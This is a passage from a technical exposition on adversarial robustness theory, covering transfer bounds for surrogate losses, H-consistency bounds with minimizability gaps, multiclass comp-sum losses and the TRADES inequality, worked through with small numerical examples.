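At $\varepsilon=d/2$ the remaining distance is zero, and the attacker can move both classes onto the same Gaussian. Then $\eta^*=1/2$ everywhere, and the lowest adversarial error is 1/2. Convex losses no longer have a transfer bound when $\varepsilon\ge d/2$.

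The failure occurs even for a very simple function, such as $f(x)=-x/100$, which slopes slightly the wrong way. With $\sigma=1$ and $d=1.4$ as before, its adversarial error at $\varepsilon=0.7$ is 0.92, yet its hinge risk is 1.014, only 0.014 above the minimum. A smaller slope brings the hinge risk even closer to the minimum without lowering the error. The function's excess hinge risk falls from 0.52 without an attacker to 0.053 at $\varepsilon=0.65$, so the hinge loss becomes steadily worse at distinguishing the function from a minimizer as the budget grows.

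With $\rho=1$, the ρ-margin risk of this function at $\varepsilon=0.7$ is almost exactly 1, and its minimum is 0.5. The excess risk of 0.5 is larger than the excess error of 0.42, as the bound of Frank and Niles-Weed requires. However, a low ρ-margin risk is not impressive in this setting, because always predicting −1 has the lowest possible adversarial error. Threshold tuning still gives convex losses a guarantee relative to that minimum, but this is unimpressive for the same reason.

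### Budgets close to zero

For the hinge loss on the Gaussian data, the adversarial bound does not approach the standard one as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. Without an attacker, an excess hinge risk of 0.0001 allows an excess error of at most 0.0001. At any positive $\varepsilon$, the alternating function with the same excess hinge risk has an excess error of about 0.0067.

The function exists at every positive budget, so this jump is not an artefact of the proofs. However, the function needs more strips as the budget shrinks. Its region of mixed signs is about 0.04 wide, and each strip can be at most $2\varepsilon$ wide for the attacker to reach the neighbouring one. Two strips are enough at $\varepsilon=0.2$, but 22 are needed at $\varepsilon=0.001$. A training method that rarely produces so many sign changes in such a small region might therefore do better than the bound at small budgets,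 though this does not follow from the bound.

Other parts of the bounds come from the proofs. In the first row of the table, Frank's bound is 13 times the sharper one, so at least that factor is avoidable. Both bounds also include terms for the additional errors that an attacker causes by responding to the classifier. At $\varepsilon=0$ there are no such errors, so these terms are unnecessary. Dropping them reduces both bounds for the hinge loss to the standard value of 0.0001. The factor of 2.62 in Frank's linear theorem is unnecessary at $\varepsilon=0$ for the same reason.

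The touching intervals behave differently from the Gaussian classes. Without an attacker, the best classifier is unique apart from regions of probability zero, but at every positive budget up to 1/2 the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique up to degeneracy. Convex losses are therefore inconsistent at each of these budgets. However, every label is certain before the attack, and a small budget can create ties only close to the boundary. The ties have mass $2\varepsilon$, so the excess error that remains after perfect training tends to 0 as the budget does.

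Frank cites another distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. Sufficiently regular data may avoid this when the budget is small, but there is no general theorem to that effect. Even if there were, consistency at small budgets would not restore the standard rate, as the Gaussian example shows.

### How far the best classifier moves

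Transfer bounds measure error relative to an adversarial Bayes classifier, which changes with the perturbation budget. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) measures how far this classifier is from the ordinary Bayes classifier. It compares the two classifiers' +1 regions within a bounded part of the input space, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point in the other.

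For Euclidean perturbations, the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the boundary of the ordinary Bayes classifier may have corners, and a constant times $\varepsilon$ if it is smooth. The main assumption is that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from this boundary. An earlier estimate by Morris and Murray gave the rate $\varepsilon^{1/(k+2)}$ for inputs with $k$ features. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that rate is 0.96, while $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

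For smooth boundaries, the new estimate also implies that the robust classifier loses little accuracy on clean data when $\varepsilon$ is small. The robust and ordinary classifiers disagree only on a strip whose width is of order $\varepsilon$, where the class densities differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. Within a bounded region, the ordinary error therefore rises by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. If the boundary has corners, the same calculation gives an increase of order $\varepsilon$.

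Morris and colleagues prove similar estimates for classifiers that minimise the adversarial error on a finite sample, but the sample size must grow like $\varepsilon^{-Ck}$, where $k$ is the number of features and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For $C=2$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $10^{20}$ examples, ignoring constant factors.

These results apply to exact minimisers of the classification risk, so they do not show how close surrogate training comes to such a minimiser. In the Gaussian example, a threshold at the midpoint is optimal for every budget below $d/2$, but the hinge guarantee weakens as the budget grows over this range, until it fails.

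A small Hausdorff distance from the best classifier also does not imply a small excess error under attack. At $\varepsilon=0.65$, the alternating function in the table is 0.07 from the best classifier and has an excess error of 0.028. Moving the best classifier's threshold by 0.07 gives a classifier at the same distance with an excess error of 0.00005.

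## Bounds within a restricted class of models

The transfer bounds so far compare a classifier with the best measurable function, which a linear model or a fixed-size network may not be able to approach.

In the two-point example, the input is 0 for label −1 and 1 for label +1, each with probability 1/2. Let $\varepsilon=0.4$, and let the class $\mathcal H$ contain the linear models $f(x)=wx+b$ with $|w|\le1$ and $|b|\le1$. The model $f(x)=x-0.5$ makes no errors under attack, but the attacker can reduce both margins to 0.1. For any model in $\mathcal H$, the smallest margins the attacker can force on the two inputs add up to at most 0.2, so the adversarial hinge risk is at least 0.9. A step function has an adversarial hinge risk of 0. The bound over all functions therefore cannot guarantee an error below 0.9 for any model in $\mathcal H$.

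An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound measures both excess risks within the class. In its simplest form, it is

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H)\big)\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal H,$$

where $R^\varepsilon_*(\mathcal H)$ and $R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H)$ are the lowest risks that models in $\mathcal H$ can reach.

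By this measure, neither $x-0.5$ nor $x+0.4$ has any excess hinge risk, although $x+0.4$ misclassifies the −1 input. The ρ-margin loss with $\rho=1$ is worse, because its lowest risk in the class is 0.5, attained by the constant score 1, while $x-0.5$ has a risk of 0.9. Minimising this loss within the class therefore gives an error of 1/2, even though the class contains a model with no errors. A bound that holds for this class needs a further term.

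### The minimizability gap

The extra term comes from averaging over inputs. Let $C^\varepsilon_\phi(f,x)$ be the expected surrogate loss at $x$ under attack, and let $\mathbb P=\mathbb P_0+\mathbb P_1$. The minimizability gap is

$$\mathcal M_\phi(\mathcal H)=R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H)-\int\inf_{f\in\mathcal H}C^\varepsilon_\phi(f,x)\,d\mathbb P(x).$$

The gap is never negative because the first term uses one model for all inputs, while the integral allows a different model for each. It is zero when a single model can come arbitrarily close to the best loss at almost every input. Let $\mathcal M_0(\mathcal H)$ be the corresponding gap for the classification error.

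In the two-point example, each input taken alone can have a loss of 0, so the gap equals the lowest risk in the class.

| Class | $\varepsilon$ | Classification gap | Hinge gap | ρ-margin gap, $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All functions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, $\lvert w\rvert\le10$, $\lvert b\rvert\le5$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, $\lvert w\rvert\le1$, $\lvert b\rvert\le1$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

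The attacker causes the gap in the second row by moving both inputs to the midpoint. In the last row, the limits on the weights cause the gap, because the model $10x-5$ has no loss at either input but is too steep for the smaller class.

If $\Gamma$ is concave and bounds the excess error at each input, averaging gives

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*(\mathcal H)+\mathcal M_0(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H)+\mathcal M_\phi(\mathcal H)\big).$$

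Zhong proves this form of the bound. If $\Gamma$ is a square root with constant 1, a surrogate gap of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.1, even if training finds the best model in the class.

Mohri and Zhong describe $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds as strictly stronger than consistency. Without an attacker, both minimizability gaps are zero when $\mathcal H$ contains all measurable functions, so the bound becomes an ordinary transfer bound. With an attacker, the gaps can be nonzero even for this class, and the bound may then not imply consistency.

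*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) gives realizable problems, where some model in the class makes no errors, as an example where the gaps vanish. The last row of the table shows that the surrogate loss must also be able to reach its minimum within the class.

### Losses with only trivial bounds

In a 2022 paper, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that convex losses have no useful $\mathcal H$-consistency bound under attack, and neither do symmetric losses, for which $\phi(t)+\phi(-t)$ is constant, as for the sigmoid. The result assumes that $\mathcal H$ contains the zero function and is regular, which means that for some input $x$ it contains a model with only positive scores within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and another with only negative scores there. Any non-decreasing $\Gamma$ that makes the bound hold for all distributions is then at least 1/2 everywhere.

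One input is enough for a proof. Put all the data at such an $x$ and make the label a coin toss. The attacker can always leave the input in place, so every model has an expected loss of at least

$$\tfrac12\big(\phi(f(x))+\phi(-f(x))\big)\;\ge\;\phi(0).$$

The inequality follows from convexity, and for a symmetric loss the two sides are equal. The zero function attains $\phi(0)$, so its excess surrogate risk is zero. If a zero score counts as an error for either label, as it does in Zhong's definition, the zero function has an error of 1. The lowest possible error is 1/2, so $\Gamma(0)\ge1/2$. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one input, so adding them does not change the bound.

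This argument depends on the treatment of zero scores that Meunier and colleagues criticised. If a zero score counts as a prediction of −1, the zero function has the lowest possible error. The theorem can then fail for a regular class that contains the zero function. One example is the class of all constant scores, since no attack can change a constant score's sign.

For linear models with a bias, the negative result does not depend on the convention. The proof uses a nearly flat linear function, as it does on the ball. For Euclidean distance and a vector $v$ of length 1, the class contains $f_n(x')=v\cdot(x'-x)/n$ once $n$ is large enough. This function has error 1 but excess hinge risk $\varepsilon/n$, so any valid $\Gamma$ is at least 1/2 at every positive excess risk.

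Massart's noise condition excludes the coin-toss label. If the original data satisfy it with margin $\alpha$, Zhong proves a linear bound for the hinge loss with the constant

$$\frac{1+2\alpha}{4\alpha\,\min(B,1)},$$

where $B$ is the limit on the bias of a linear model. For the sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(kt)$, $\tanh(kB)$ replaces $\min(B,1)$. At $\alpha=0.25$ and $B\ge1$, the hinge constant is 1.5, which equals the lower limit found earlier for bounds over all functions.

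Frank's linear bound needs the noise condition to hold after the attack, while Zhong's needs it only for the original data because its bound includes the gaps. On the touching intervals with $\varepsilon=0.1$, every label is certain, so $\alpha=1/2$ and the constant is 1. The same argument covers the class of all functions, for which the classification gap is 0.1 and the hinge gap is 0.2. At $n=100$, the alternating function has an excess hinge risk of 0.002, so the bound on its excess error is $0.002+0.2-0.1=0.102$, and the actual excess error is 0.1. The bound is almost exact, but because the gaps add 0.1, it can never guarantee an excess error below 0.1 on this data.

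### The ρ-margin loss with linear models and small networks

For the ρ-margin loss, Zhong gives a bound that holds for all distributions:

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*(\mathcal H)\;\le\;K\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H)+\mathcal M_\phi(\mathcal H)\big)-\mathcal M_0(\mathcal H).$$

The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and $\varepsilon<1$. The constant $K$ depends on the class.

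| Class | Limits | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $w\cdot x+b$ | $\lVert w\rVert\le W$, $\lvert b\rvert\le B$ | $\rho/\min(B,\rho)$ |
| One hidden layer, $\sum_j u_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x+b)$ | $\sum_j\lvert u_j\rvert\le\Lambda$, $\lVert w_j\rVert\le W$, $\lvert b\rvert\le B$ | $\rho/\min(\Lambda B,\rho)$ |

To see where the linear constant comes from, consider the largest score that a model can guarantee throughout the ball around $x$. It is

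$$r(x)=B+W\max(0,\|x\|-\varepsilon).$$

Let $k(x)=\min(1,r(x)/\rho)$. For either label, the loss at $x$ is at least $1-k(x)$, and it is 1 if the model has the wrong sign for that label. The lowest expected loss is therefore $1-\max(\eta,1-\eta)\,k(x)$. If the attacker can reach both signs, the expected loss is 1, so the excess surrogate risk is $\max(\eta,1-\eta)\,k(x)$ and the excess error is $\max(\eta,1-\eta)$. If every score in the ball has the sign of the less likely label, the excess error is $|2\eta-1|$ and the excess surrogate risk is at least $|2\eta-1|\,k(x)$. In both cases, the excess error is at most $1/k(x)$ times the excess surrogate risk.

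The factor $k(x)$ is smallest within distance $\varepsilon$ of the origin, where a steeper slope does not help and $r(x)=B$, so neither $W$ nor the budget appears in $K$. Both matter if the inputs stay away from the origin. With $B=0.2$, $W=1$ and $\rho=1$, the general constant is 5. If every input is at least 0.7 from the origin, the constant falls to 1.25 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and to 2.5 at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

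The two-point example shows how the constant multiplies the gap. Suppose $W=1$, $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$ as before, but $B$ is lowered to 0.5, which makes the constant 2. When each input is considered separately, the lowest possible loss is 0 for the +1 input and 0.5 for the −1 input, for an average of 0.25. The lowest risk of any single model is 0.5, so the surrogate gap is 0.25. The model $f(x)=x+0.5$ attains this lowest risk, so the bound on its excess error comes entirely from the gap and equals $2(0+0.25)=0.5$. The bound is exact because the model misclassifies one of the two inputs.

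If $B\ge\rho$, then $k(x)=1$ everywhere, and the surrogate loss and the classification error have the same minimum at each input. The minimum risks and gaps then cancel, leaving

$$R^\varepsilon(f)\le R^\varepsilon_\phi(f).$$

This is the simple inequality from the first section, which holds without any theory of restricted classes. Zhong calls such cases trivial but argues they are worth stating because no better bound of this form exists. In one of Zhong's simulations, the model $-5x$ misclassifies 7/8 of the inputs under an attack of size 0.1, and the ρ-margin, hinge and sigmoid risks all approach the same value as the data concentrate near the edge of the attackable region. This confirms that the inequality can be exact but does not show how close a trained model is to the best one in its class.

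### Why the bound does not imply consistency

Awasthi and colleagues proved that, without assumptions on the data, no continuous loss is consistent for linear models under attack. The ρ-margin loss is continuous and has an $\mathcal H$-consistency bound for all distributions, which seems to contradict their theorem.

The gap resolves the contradiction because, even when the excess surrogate risk tends to zero, the bound still allows an excess error of up to $K\mathcal M_\phi(\mathcal H)-\mathcal M_0(\mathcal H)$. The bound implies consistency only when this quantity is zero.

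The two results also use different classes. The 2021 theorem covers models with no bias and a weight vector of length exactly 1. With $B=0$, the constant $\rho/\min(B,\rho)$ is infinite, because a model without a bias cannot give every point near the origin the same sign. Adding a bias does not restore consistency. The models in the two-point class have a bias, but the one with the lowest ρ-margin risk still misclassifies half the data.

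The limit on the size of the scores is what makes the ρ-margin loss fail. Suppose instead that the class contains $cf$ for every model $f$ in it and every $c>0$. Multiplying $f$ by a large $c$ pushes every positive margin above $\rho$ and leaves every negative margin negative. The ρ-margin risk of $cf$ therefore tends to the adversarial error of $f$, if a smallest margin of exactly 0 counts as an error. The lowest ρ-margin risk in the class then equals the lowest adversarial error, so

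$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*(\mathcal H)\;\le\;R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H).$$

This bound has constant 1 and no gap term, and it holds for all data. It covers linear models with unbounded weights and bias, and networks of any fixed architecture with unbounded weights and biases in the output layer. If adding a constant to a model also keeps it in the class, the exact bound for the shifted sigmoid holds for the class too, because its proof compares $f$ only with the classifiers $f-t$ and $f+t$.

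In practice, weight decay and finite training time limit the scores. Reducing $\rho$ has the same effect as raising these limits, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the margin to $\rho$. In the two-point example with weights up to 1, the score function $x-0.5$ has zero loss at $\rho=0.1$.

Awasthi and colleagues observed a similar effect in a simulation with linear models of unit length. A line separated the classes with a margin of 0.109, just above the budget of 0.1. Minimising an ordinary ramp loss gave an adversarial error of about 8%, although a model with no errors existed. Minimising a ρ-margin loss narrow enough to reach zero within that margin found this model.

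When labels are noisy, the harm can be smaller. In another simulation, inputs lay on a circle and a quarter of the labels in one quadrant were wrong. Training with the hinge, ramp or logistic loss gave a direction about 37 degrees from the best one, but this raised the adversarial error only from 0.500 to 0.526.

They also proved a consistency theorem for calibrated losses evaluated at the worst perturbation. It assumes that some model in the class makes no errors under attack, and that some model in the class reaches the lowest ordinary surrogate risk of any function. These assumptions are not enough when the weights are bounded. If the two-point class allows $|w|\le2$, the model $2x-1$ satisfies both, since it makes no errors under attack and has an ordinary ρ-margin risk of 0 at $\rho=1$. But its adversarial ρ-margin risk is 0.8, and the constant score 1 still has the lowest adversarial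 ρ-margin risk in the class, 0.5. The second assumption should concern the adversarial surrogate risk. The problem does not affect the networks to which they apply the theorem, because those networks have unbounded output weights.

### More than two labels

With $n$ labels, a model gives each label $y$ a score $s_y(x)$ and predicts the label with the highest score. An input counts as an error if the attacker can move it to a point where the model predicts a wrong label. The negative result for convex losses also holds for several common multiclass losses, since the two-label case already provides a counterexample.

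Zhong obtains positive results for comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks. A comp-sum loss first adds up a penalty for each wrong label, then applies an increasing function to the sum. The family is

$$G_\omega(u)=\frac{(1+u)^{1-\omega}-1}{1-\omega},\qquad G_1(u)=\ln(1+u).$$

In the standard losses, the penalty for a wrong label $y'$ is $e^{-(s_y-s_{y'})}$. The adversarial version replaces the exponential by the ρ-margin loss, written $\phi_\rho$, and takes the worst perturbation:

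$$\tilde\ell(s,x,y)=\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}G_\omega\Big(\sum_{y'\ne y}\phi_\rho\big(s_y(x')-s_{y'}(x')\big)\Big).$$

The theorem makes two assumptions about the class. It must treat all labels alike. For each input, it must also contain a model that ranks the labels in the same order throughout the attacker's ball and keeps their scores at least $\rho$ apart. The bound is then

$$R^\varepsilon(s)-R^\varepsilon_*(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\frac{1}{G_\omega(1)}\big(R^\varepsilon_{\tilde\ell}(s)-R^\varepsilon_{\tilde\ell,*}(\mathcal H)+\mathcal M_{\tilde\ell}(\mathcal H)\big)-\mathcal M_0(\mathcal H).$$

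Zhong's thesis has $G_\omega(1)$ in place of $1/G_\omega(1)$, which cannot be correct. With $\omega=1$, two possible labels and a single input whose label is certain, a wrong prediction has an excess error of 1 and an excess surrogate risk of $\ln2\approx0.69$, so the printed bound would require $1\le0.48$.

A short argument confirms the corrected constant. At a given input, the expected loss is lowest when the scores rank the labels by probability and are at least $\rho$ apart. If a model ranks a less likely label first, swapping it with the most likely one lowers the expected loss by at least $G_\omega(1)$ times the difference in their probabilities. If the attacker can change the prediction, the top-ranked label also has a loss of at least $G_\omega(1)$. In both cases, the excess surrogate risk is at least $G_\omega(1)$ times the excess error.

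The table compares these constants with Zhong's bounds for the standard losses without an attacker. In it, $\delta$ is the excess surrogate risk, and both columns leave out the gaps.

| $\omega$ | Standard loss | Bound without an attacker | Constant for the adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum-exponential | $\sqrt{2\delta}$ | 1 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | $\sqrt{2\delta}$ | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | Generalised cross-entropy | $\sqrt{2\sqrt n\,\delta}$ | 1.71 |
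| 2 | Mean absolute error | $n\delta$ | 2 |

The adversarial bounds are all linear, and their constants do not depend on the number of labels. The last column is not a ranking of the losses, because dividing each loss by $G_\omega(1)$ would make every constant 1.

Zhong notes in the chapter on two labels that the gap in these bounds is positive in general. Zhong's statement that the gaps are zero in most common cases is too optimistic for adversarial losses, as the touching intervals show.

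### What the smooth version gives up

Because the ρ-margin loss is flat for most margins, Zhong replaces $\tilde\ell$ by a larger loss that is easier to minimise. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the vector of the $n-1$ differences $s_y(x)-s_{y'}(x)$. The smooth adversarial comp-sum loss is

$$G_\omega\Big(\sum_{y'\ne y}e^{-(s_y(x)-s_{y'}(x))/\rho}\Big)+\nu\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\|\Delta(x')-\Delta(x)\|_2 .$$

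The first term is an ordinary comp-sum loss at the unperturbed input, and the second penalises changes in the score differences under allowed perturbations. Since $G_\omega$ has slope at most 1 and $\phi_\rho$ has slope at most $1/\rho$, an attack can raise the ρ-margin version by at most $\sqrt{n-1}/\rho$ times the change in $\Delta$. The exponential is also at least as large as $\phi_\rho$, so the smooth loss is at least $\tilde\ell$ whenever $\nu\ge\sqrt{n-1}/\rho$. With ten labels and $\rho=1$, this condition becomes $\nu\ge3$, but Zhong's experiments use $\nu=1$.

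Because the smooth loss is larger, its risk can replace the first risk on the right-hand side of the bound. But the bound still subtracts the minimum of $\tilde\ell$, not that of the smooth loss, so the right-hand side may be positive even when the smooth loss is perfectly minimised.

For a coin-toss label at a single input and cross-entropy, the lowest smooth risk is $\ln2\approx0.693$, while the lowest risk for $\tilde\ell$ is half of that. After perfect training, the bound still allows an excess error of $0.347/0.693=0.5$. A model can have this excess error, for example when $\rho=\nu=1$ and the score difference is 0 at the input and ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 within the attacker's reach. The smooth risk is then only 0.01 above its minimum, but the adversarial error is 1 instead of 1/2, which is the same weakness the convex losses have.

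The bound is more useful when the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and the model is flexible enough to keep its scores large and constant around each input. Both terms of the smooth loss can then approach zero, and the adversarial error is at most the smooth risk divided by $G_\omega(1)$.

A linear model cannot keep its scores constant without giving every input the same score. In the two-point example with $\varepsilon=0.4$, cross-entropy and $\rho=\nu=1$, let the score difference between the labels be $wx+b$. The best bias for a given $w\ge0$ is $-w/2$, which gives a smooth risk of

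$$\ln(1+e^{-w/2})+0.4\,w.$$

This increases with $w$, and negative values of $w$ are worse, so the minimum is at $w=0$, where both labels have the same score everywhere. The resulting classifier has an error of 1/2, although a threshold at 0.5 would make no errors. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the penalty is weaker, and the minimum is at $w\approx2.8$ with the threshold at 0.5.

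## Choosing a training loss with these bounds

A transfer bound converts excess surrogate risk into excess error, but choosing a loss also requires knowing how small training can make the excess surrogate risk. Let $\hat f$ be the model that training produces, and let $f_n$ be the model in the class $\mathcal H$ with the lowest adversarial surrogate risk on the $n$ training examples. Then

$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(\hat f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}=\underbrace{R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R^\varepsilon_\phi(f_n)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}(\mathcal H)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R^\varepsilon_\phi(\hat f)-R^\varepsilon_\phi(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

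This splits the estimation error from the first section into a part due to the finite sample and an optimisation error, which arises when training does not reach the sample minimum. The optimisation error can be negative, because a model from early in training sometimes does better on new data than the exact minimiser.

The transfer bound applies to the sum of the three errors, which is the excess surrogate risk. If the errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, their sum is 0.04. For the ρ-margin loss, the bound guarantees an excess adversarial error of at most 0.04. For the logistic loss, it guarantees at most 0.24 with a tuned threshold, and there is no guarantee for general data with the threshold at 0. But the three errors depend on the loss, so the same total may be much harder to reach with one loss than with another.

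### How fast the surrogate risk falls

In *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024) bound the approximation and estimation errors of adversarially trained neural networks. The networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, and have a limit $K$ on how steeply the score can change. The inputs have $d$ features between 0 and 1, and the target function has smoothness $r\ge1$, which roughly means that its first $r$ derivatives are bounded. The loss must be Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded, as with the hinge, logistic and ρ-margin losses.

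Steeper networks approximate the target better, and the approximation error is about $K^{-r/(d+1)}$. They also have to be larger, which raises the estimation error. With the best balance, the adversarial excess surrogate risk is at most of order

$$n^{-r/(2d+3r)}+\varepsilon\,n^{-(d+3r-1)/(2d+3r)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed budget the second term shrinks faster than the first, so the budget does not change the rate.

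This rate is slow in high dimensions. With two features and smoothness 2, it is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so with the same smoothness, halving the bound would take $2^{3075}$ times as many. Liu and colleagues do not know whether their rate is the best possible. Real images probably have far more structure than the theorem assumes, so the bound does not predict how many images a network needs.

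The theorem also uses a different benchmark from the transfer bounds. Liu and colleagues compare the trained network with the best function in either the smooth class or the network class, which may still have some approximation error relative to the best measurable function. For example, let the two classes be uniform on $[0,0.5]$ and $[0.5,1]$, with $\varepsilon=0.05$. The minimum adversarial hinge risk is then 0.2 over all functions but 0.8 over functions with slope at most 1. A network needs a slope of 20 to reach 0.2.

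They also derive a bound on the adversarial classification error, but it contains a term of order $\varepsilon$ that more data cannot remove, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$ it does not show that the error tends to its minimum. The bound also requires the label probabilities before the attack to be at least a fixed distance from 1/2, and some smooth function to attain the minimum clean surrogate risk.

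All of these results assume that training finds the exact minimiser on the sample, so there is no optimisation error to bound.

### A linear bound against a square root

Which loss has the better guarantee depends on both the transfer bound and how quickly the surrogate risk falls. If a loss with a linear bound has surrogate risk that falls like $n^{-a}$, a loss with a square-root bound gives a better guarantee only if its surrogate risk falls faster than $n^{-2a}$.

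The rates of Liu and colleagues favour the linear bound for estimation error. They prove a faster rate for the squared loss in regression, $n^{-2r/(2d+5r)}$, if the budget shrinks as the sample grows. For scores between −1 and 1, the squared loss equals the squared hinge, whose transfer bound is $0.87\sqrt\delta$ with a tuned threshold. The square root makes the rate $n^{-r/(2d+5r)}$, which is slower than the linear bound's $n^{-r/(2d+3r)}$ for every $d$ and $r$.

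When there is no attacker and the only error comes from optimisation, a square-root bound with a smooth loss gives a faster rate than a linear bound with the hinge loss. Accelerated gradient descent on a smooth convex objective has an optimisation error of order $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps, and the square-root bound converts this to $1/T$. The standard subgradient method on a convex objective with corners, such as the hinge risk, has an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, and the linear bound keeps that order. The table omits constants and logarithms from the surrogate rates and considers one source of error at a time.

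| Source of error | Loss | Excess surrogate risk | Transfer bound | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation, $n=10^6$, $d=r=2$ | ρ-margin | $n^{-1/5}=0.063$ | $\delta$ | 0.063 |
| Estimation, same data | squared | $n^{-2/7}=0.019$ | $0.87\sqrt\delta$ | 0.12 |
| Optimisation, $T=10^4$, no attacker | hinge | $T^{-1/2}=0.01$ | $\delta$ | 0.01 |
| Optimisation, $T=10^4$, no attacker | logistic | $T^{-2}=10^{-8}$ | $\sqrt{2\delta}$ | 0.00014 |

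Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, studied this trade-off in the standard setting with the smoothed hinge loss

$$\phi(t)=\frac1k\ln\big(1+e^{k(1-t)}\big).$$

As $k$ grows, this loss approaches the hinge. A smaller $k$ makes the loss smoother, which lowers both the optimisation error and the bound on the estimation error but weakens the transfer bound. They conclude that the best $k$ depends on all three effects.

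Mahdavi and colleagues have the direction of the trade-off right, but their transfer formula gives too small a bound on excess error. Suppose that $k=1$ and every input has label +1 with probability 0.55. A score of 0 everywhere has excess surrogate risk 0.0135, for which the formula gives a bound of 0.071, but the actual excess error is 0.1.

A correct bound follows from comparing the scores 0 and 1/2, as with other losses that are nearly straight around margin 0:

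$$R(f)-R_*\;\le\;2\,\big(R_\phi(f)-R_{\phi,*}\big)+\frac{2e^{-k/2}}{k}.$$

At $k=20$, the last term is less than 0.000005. A moderately smoothed hinge loss therefore has a nearly linear transfer bound, and accelerated gradient descent still applies.

Much of the optimisation advantage disappears in adversarial training. The adversarial loss is the maximum of many smooth losses, one for each perturbation, so it can have a corner where the worst perturbation changes. For deep networks the objective is also non-convex, so the $1/T^2$ rate does not apply even without an attacker. The estimation comparison is therefore closer to the adversarial problem, but it also rests on upper bounds that may be loose.

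### The TRADES bound

TRADES, a widely used training method, comes from a different inequality. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. For a calibrated loss with $\phi(0)\ge1$ and any $\lambda>0$, they prove

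$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R_*\;\le\;\Psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R_{\phi,*}\big)+\int\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)d\mathbb P(x).$$

The standard transfer bound controls the natural error. The last term controls the boundary error, because whenever an attacker can change the sign of the score, some reachable $x'$ has $f(x)f(x')\le0$, and the loss there is at least 1.

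TRADES minimises the clean surrogate risk plus the last term. The parameter $\lambda$ balances the two, and a smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on robustness. For more than two labels, TRADES replaces $\phi$ with the cross-entropy loss and penalises differences between the predicted probabilities at $x$ and $x'$.

This inequality compares the adversarial error with $R_*$, the lowest error without an attacker, so it is not a transfer bound in the sense used so far. On the touching intervals, $R_*=0$, but every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 0.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the right-hand side is at least 0.1 even for an optimal classifier. With the hinge loss and $\lambda=1$, the step function with scores −1 and +1 has an adversarial error of exactly 0.1, while the bound gives 0.2.

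The difference is larger in an example from Zhang and colleagues. The inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can make it wrong on every input. Always predicting +1 gives an adversarial error of 1/2, the lowest possible. TRADES tends towards the constant classifier as $\lambda$ approaches 0 and towards the striped one as $\lambda$ grows, so for some values of $\lambda$, minimising its objective does not ensure the lowest adversarial error.

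Zhang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Let $B$ be the last term in their inequality. If the loss tends to 0 at large margins and there are at least two possible inputs, then for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and every $\xi>0$ there exist a distribution, a function $f$ and a $\lambda$ such that $R^\varepsilon(f)-R_*=\theta$ and

$$\Psi(\theta-B)\;\le\;R_\phi(f)-R_{\phi,*}\;\le\;\Psi(\theta-B)+\xi.$$

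This shows that the inequality is nearly exact in some cases, but not that it is nearly exact for a given dataset or a fixed $\lambda$. For a convex loss, an example in which no attack works is enough to show that the inequality can be nearly exact. Suppose every input has label +1 with probability $(1+\theta)/2$, and let $f$ be a negative constant close to 0. No perturbation changes the prediction, and $B$ tends to 0 as $\lambda$ does. This leaves the standard bound, which was already known to be tight.

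*THAT* (2021), a paper on a related training method, points out that the tightness is also specific to two labels. With many labels, the usual TRADES penalty sums a term for every label, and the many unlikely labels can dominate the total.

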